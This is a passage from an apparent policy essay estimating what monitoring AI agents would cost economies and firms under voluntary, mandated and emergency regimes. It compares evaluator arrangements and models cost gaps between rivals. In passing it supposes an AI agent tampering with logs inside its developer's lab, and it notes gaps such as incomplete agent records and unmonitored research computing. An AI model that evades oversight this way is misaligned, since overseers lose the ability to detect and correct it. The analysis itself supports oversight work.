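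Outside evaluators can be stricter, but they usually need the developer's permission to examine its systems. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied on OpenAI for access and computing. The permanent access Anthropic has promised evaluators would make them more independent, if the company can't withdraw that access after a harsh report.

Outsiders can't easily tell when a developer skips monitoring. The public learned about the break-in because it had victims, but an agent that tampers with logs inside its developer's own lab may not have any. OpenAI has borne some of the loss, since it has paid for a long investigation and faces California's lawsuit. But American developers don't need a license or insurance to train a model, and the fines under California's SB 53 are small for companies of OpenAI's size.

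As with nuclear utilities, a disaster at one AI company could bring public anger and new rules for all of them. But unlike the utilities, AI companies don't have to pay for one another's accidents. Suppose five developers agreed to split equally the part of any loss above $1 billion caused by one of their models. A $6 billion accident would then cost each of the other four $1 billion, so each developer would want to inspect the rest before signing. Those inspections would require them to show their systems to direct competitors, which utilities in 1979 mostly didn't have to do.

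A version of the Gujarat system would avoid that problem. A public body could assign an evaluator to each developer and pay it from a pool that developers fund according to how much computing they use. A second evaluator would recheck a random fifth of the results. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and an AI lab's systems are probably at least as hard to learn.

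The rechecks would be harder to trust than those in Gujarat, where the engineering colleges took their own samples. AI evaluators would depend on the developer's records of what its agents did, and two evaluators reading the same incomplete record would both miss whatever it left out. Evaluators would need a separate count of the work done on the developer's chips to tell when a run was missing from the records.

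## How large an overhead for monitoring AI could last

Nobody has measured what an economy would spend on monitoring AI if AI did much of its work. But a rough estimate needs only four numbers, and a reader who doubts one of them can substitute another:

monitoring overhead, as a share of output = a × u × k + h

Here a is spending on running AI, not counting the monitors, as a share of output; u is the share of that work that is monitored; k is the cost of automated monitoring relative to the work it covers; and h is the cost of human review as a share of output. Suppose a village produces $1,000 a year and spends $20 of it on running AI. If it monitors half of that work, at 20% of the cost of the work monitored, and spends $1 on human review, monitoring costs $20 × 50% × 20% + $1 = $3 in total, or 0.3% of output.

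The formula leaves out delay. If pauses and false alarms wasted 1% of AI work in an economy that spent 20% of its output on AI, they would add at least 0.2% of output to the cost of monitoring.

### How much economies spend on running AI

Economists have to estimate *a* indirectly because the American national accounts have no line for AI (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*). The estimate depends heavily on what they count. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited figures for 2025, which range from $37 billion for American companies' spending on generative AI to $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide.

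*An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. That is a little under 0.2% of world output.

Revenue overstates the cost of running AI, because it also covers research, salaries and profit. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that AI revenue in 2025 amply covered the computing used to serve customers. OpenAI spent about two-thirds of its product revenue on inference compute late that year, while figures from Kahn put Anthropic's cost of serving customers at 15% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Applied to $200 billion of revenue, those shares put *a*, the cost of running AI as a share of world output, between 0.03% and 0.12%. Neither includes the AI that developers run for their own research, so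 0.1% seems a fair round figure. Monitoring all of that AI at a 20% overhead would cost 0.02% of world output, or about $22 billion a year.

Spending on building AI is much higher. Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment will take 1.8% of American output in 2026 and 2.8% by 2028. Fortune (2026) quotes a similar estimate of about 2% in 2026 for the largest cloud companies alone. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calculates that building data centers has raised American output by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of what goes into them. But companies must pay for imported chips too, so the investment figures are a better guide to what running AI will cost. If companies keep replacing chips as they wear out, the yearly cost of using them will be close to the yearly investment. On that reasoning, *a* could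 reach 2% in the United States within a few years, although some of the chips will train models or serve customers abroad.

An a of 20% is far beyond any of these projections. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) describes a Brookings paper in which American spending on AI infrastructure averages 3.63% of output through 2032. If spending on running AI tripled every year from 0.1% of output, it would pass 2% in under three years and 20% in under five. For AI revenue, You and Bye do a similar calculation, which they call very naive. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that most American firms used AI little or not at all as of mid-2026, so a great deal would have to change before a reached 20%.

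### Three cases

| | Small AI sector | Large AI sector | Large AI sector with many human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on running AI, a | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Share monitored, u | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Relative cost of monitoring, k | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| Automated monitoring, a × u × k | 0.4% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Human review, h | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Total, as a share of output | 0.4% | 3% | 3.2% |

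Most of these inputs are guesses:

| Input | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| a of about 0.1% today | Measured, roughly | AI revenue, reduced to the cost of computing |
| a of 2% or 20% | Assumed | 2% is close to current American investment, 20% is far above it |
| u of 50% or 100% | Assumed | OpenAI says which work it monitors but not what share of its computing that is |
| k of 20% | Borrowed | OpenAI's estimate for its own monitored work, which varies by workload |
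| k of 1% | Borrowed | Anthropic's classifiers for conversations |
| h of 0%, 1% or 3% | Assumed | OpenAI pages staff about its most serious alarms but hasn't published the cost |

Spending even a small share of output on human review would employ a lot of people. If labor receives 60% of output, human review at 1% of output (h = 1%) takes 1.7% of the wage bill. In the United States, at average pay, that is nearly 3 million reviewers, more than twice the number of security guards. An h of 3% would take 5% of the wage bill and employ more than 8 million people. If AI replaced so many workers that labor's share fell to 40%, the same 3% of output would take 7.5% of the wage bill.

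Automated checks may get cheaper than the 1% in the last case. *MCAIR* (2026) describes a probe for catching agents whose behavior doesn't match their stated reasoning or evidence, and reports that scoring one model call takes less than 0.2 milliseconds. That would add less than 0.01% to a two-second call, excluding the time to copy the model's internal activity to the processor that scores it and the cost of investigating whatever the probe flags. But even free automated checks would save only 0.2% of output in the case with many reviewers, because people account for 94% of the cost.

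### Older costs on the same base

To compare these cases with what economies already spend, we also have to express the older figures as shares of output. If we assume a labor share of 60%, a cost equal to 1% of the wage bill is 0.6% of output.

| Cost | Share of the wage bill | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Private security guards | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Compliance staff, strict definition | 1.34% | 0.8% |
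| Compliance staff, broad definition | 3.33% | 2.0% |
| Supervisors' checking, if it takes a quarter of their time | about 4% | 2.4% |
| All guard labor on a payroll | about 20% | 12% |

The last two rows assume that supervisors and other guard labor earn average pay. Since managers usually earn more, both figures may be too low.

The broad compliance figure of 2.0% may be somewhat too high. Trebbi and colleagues put the national total for 2014 at $239 billion, which was 1.4% of American output of about $17.6 trillion, or 1.6% with equipment. Their figure is lower partly because it covers pay at private workplaces, while a 60% labor share also includes benefits and government employees. Either way, the American economy has had compliance costs of around 1 or 2% of output for years. The small AI sector would add less than half that amount, and the two large ones would add more than the full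 amount.

Guard labor gives at most a loose upper bound on how much monitoring an economy can sustain. The 12% figure includes soldiers and all of supervisors' working hours, and an economy would still need most of this labor if it stopped checking its workers. So the figure shows that a rich country can keep many people in jobs that involve some guarding or supervision, but not that it would pay 12% of output for monitoring alone.

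Some monitoring of AI would also replace monitoring of people. If agents take over half the work that supervisors now check, part of the 2.4% becomes available to monitor the agents. An overhead of 3% in a heavily automated economy might therefore be a net increase of closer to 2%.

### What one firm would face

An overhead of 0.4% of output would be hard to notice in a national budget. For the firms that sell AI, the same monitoring is a much larger cost. If c is computing's share of what it costs to provide one unit of service, then

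rise in unit cost = c × u × k

If c is one-half, k is 20% and all the work is monitored, unit cost rises by 10%. A rival that skips the monitoring could then charge $100 for a service that costs the monitoring firm $110 to provide.

One-half is a reasonable figure for computing's share of a large developer's costs. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, which was 53% of the operating expenses given by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

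Other figures for Anthropic put computing at a higher share of costs. Kahn counts $12.1 billion in costs for serving customers and for research computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. The revenue and operating loss in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) imply total costs of $17.0 billion, so computing would be as much as 71% of them. Full monitoring would then raise costs by 14%. The two sets of figures don't reconcile, probably because they define computing differently.

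Of that $12.1 billion, $2.4 billion went to serving customers. Monitoring that part at a 20% overhead would have raised Anthropic's total costs by about 3%. Monitoring all the research computing would have added another 11%, though much of it may have gone to training steps that an agent monitor doesn't cover. A rival that monitors less may therefore save the most inside its research lab, where customers can't see the difference.

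Anthropic could absorb a 10% rise in costs, but not comfortably. Nolan reports an adjusted operating margin of 15% in the third quarter, down from 19%. For every $100 of revenue the company had $85 of adjusted costs, so a 10% rise would add $8.50 and leave a margin of 6.5%. Raising prices instead would be risky, since customers can easily leave. Price reductions and discounts already cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5% of its third-quarter sales.

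Still, AI developers accept large extra costs when they are growing fast. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term deals. Assuming a 25% premium, Anthropic paid an extra $1 billion, nearly 6% of its operating expenses, because it needed the chips at once.

Technical progress also makes the gap look smaller when it is measured in time. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a firm whose monitor adds 20% to its computing has the computing costs its rival had two months earlier. That delay is short in an industry where some customers still use last year's models, but it lasts for as long as only this firm pays for a monitor, because the rival keeps improving too.

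The gap also depends on how scarce chips are. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly to computing and infrastructure, and owes much of that even if its customers use little. If it has idle chips, running a monitor on them will cost little more than the electricity. In a shortage, the company has to make up for the chips the monitor uses by getting more at short-term prices, or turn customers away. Companies are therefore most likely to cut monitoring when demand for AI is growing faster than the supply of chips.

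Monitoring raises costs by a smaller percentage for companies that buy AI and build it into their own products. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* estimates that when a customer pays $100 for the coding tool Cursor, about $60 goes to model developers, who spend about $30 of it on computing. Monitoring that adds 20% to computing costs would add $6, which is 10% of what the model developer receives but 6% of what the customer pays. For a software firm that spends 2% of its budget on such tools, the increase is 0.12% of its costs. The firm could easily afford this, but the coding tool's maker has a strong reason to look for a developer that doesn't charge the extra 10%.

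### How rules change the gap

A common rule can remove the advantage of skipping monitoring, though it doesn't make monitoring cheaper. In the following table, an unmonitored unit of service costs $100, of which $50 is computing. The careful firm monitors everything, which adds 20% to its computing cost, so its unit cost is always $110.

| Situation | Rival's unit cost | Careful firm's extra cost |
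|---|---|---|
| No rule, and the rival monitors nothing | $100 | 10% |
| A rule covers all work, and both firms obey | $110 | 0% |
| A rule covers all work, but the rival secretly skips a fifth | $108 | 1.9% |
| A rule covers half of all work, and the rival does no more | $105 | 4.8% |
| A rule covers all work, but the rival has a monitor that costs half as much | $105 | 4.8% |
| A rule covers the careful firm but not a foreign rival | $100 | 10% |

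If a rule requires monitoring of all AI work and every firm obeys it, a firm loses sales only if customers buy less AI overall. If the rule covers only some of the work, a firm that monitors more than required still has higher costs than its competitors, though the difference is smaller than with no rule. That may be acceptable if the rule covers the most dangerous half of the work, but it gives firms a reason to describe dangerous work as harmless.

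A cost gap between firms can be useful when it comes from a cheaper monitor. If a rule sets how much misconduct a monitor has to catch, and someone tests whether it does, a firm that meets the rule at half the price deserves its advantage, and its rivals have a reason to copy it. If the rule sets only how much to spend, nobody gains by making monitoring cheaper.

Foreign rivals are a limited problem in the United States so far. Many of the best open models, which anyone can download and run, come from China. Carollo and colleagues report that fewer than 6% of American consumers who used AI in March 2026 used open models, and that the share was also below 6% in a separate set of business data. But open models have become much more popular on low-cost services that let software developers switch easily between models. Those customers probably compare prices more carefully than most, so they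 would be the first to leave if monitoring made American models 10% more expensive. A monitoring rule for model developers would do little about this, since the foreign developer may not be the one running the model. Applying the rule to whoever runs the model and sells the service in the United States would cover American and Chinese models alike.

A domestic monitoring requirement helps even a firm that also sells abroad. Suppose the firm makes 70% of its sales at home, where every seller has to monitor, and 30% abroad, where its rivals don't. If it matches its rivals' prices abroad and absorbs the cost of monitoring there, it bears a 10% cost on 30% of its sales, or 3% overall.

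### What could last under different regimes

No study has measured how large a cost gap an AI developer can bear for years, so the ranges in this table are judgments. Their conversion to shares of output is based on the assumption that computing is half the cost of AI services. An economy that spends 2% of output on computing to run AI then spends 4% on AI services, and a 10% rise in the cost of those services equals 0.4% of output.

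| Regime | Rise in unit cost | Share of output if a is 2% | Share of output if a is 20% | What moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, lasting years | 1–3% | 0.04–0.12% | 0.4–1.2% | Cost of the automated monitor, k |
| Mandated for every rival, lasting years | 5–15% | 0.2–0.6% | 2–6% | Amount of human review, h |
| Emergency, lasting weeks or months | 20–50% | 0.8–2% | 8–20% | How long it lasts |

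The voluntary range is low because a firm bears the whole cost gap itself. A 3% rise in costs would have taken about a sixth of Anthropic's third-quarter margin. Under Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit, that rise would make sense only if the firm otherwise expected to lose more than 8% of its costs to incidents that monitoring could help prevent, unless customers or penalties made up the difference. Firms would probably spend about 1% of costs or less on checks that mainly protect outsiders. Fewer than 6% of exempt American companies voluntarily pay for an outside check of their internal controls, even though it would cost many of them less than 1%.

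OpenAI's 20% overhead is consistent with this range because it applies only to monitored computing. If computing is half of OpenAI's costs and the company monitors less than 30% of it, total costs rise by less than 3%. Anthropic also seems willing to pay for some measures even if its rivals don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-offering document as promising to let evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but to slow its development only if the whole industry does. Hosting a few evaluators costs far less than delaying a release.

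A cheaper monitor would change the voluntary case more than anything else. A firm that will accept a 3% rise can monitor only 30% of its computing when k is 20%. If k falls to 5%, it can monitor all of it with a 2.5% rise.

A legal mandate could sustain a larger overhead, because rivals would have to meet it too and couldn't undercut a firm by monitoring less. The bottom of the range, 5%, is slightly above what the most heavily regulated industries spend on compliance staff as a share of pay. The top is well below the quarter or more of a clinical trial's budget that once went to checking data against medical records. Drug companies cut that spending once regulators encouraged them to. If AI became a very large part of the economy, legislators would probably object long before monitoring cost 6% of output, three times the broad estimate for all compliance staff. About 2 or 3% seems more likely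 to last.

Under a mandate, the overhead depends mostly on how many cases people have to review. If a job costs $2 in total, including $1 of computing, and each review costs $20, then having a person review one job in 1,000 adds 2 cents per job, or 1% of its total cost. Reviewing one in 100 adds 20 cents, or 10%, which is as much as a full automated monitor adds at today's rate of 20% of computing costs.

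Emergency measures can cost far more because nobody expects to keep paying for them. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted about 25 days in total, so any work that stopped completely both times lost 7% of the year. A 50% rise in unit cost that lasts a month adds about 4% to the year's costs, which is below the bottom of the mandated range. The same rise for a whole year could ruin a developer with a 15% margin. If a is 20%, emergency monitoring would take 8 to 20% of output while it lasted. At that cost, a government would be more likely to order companies to stop the most dangerous work than to pay to monitor all of it.
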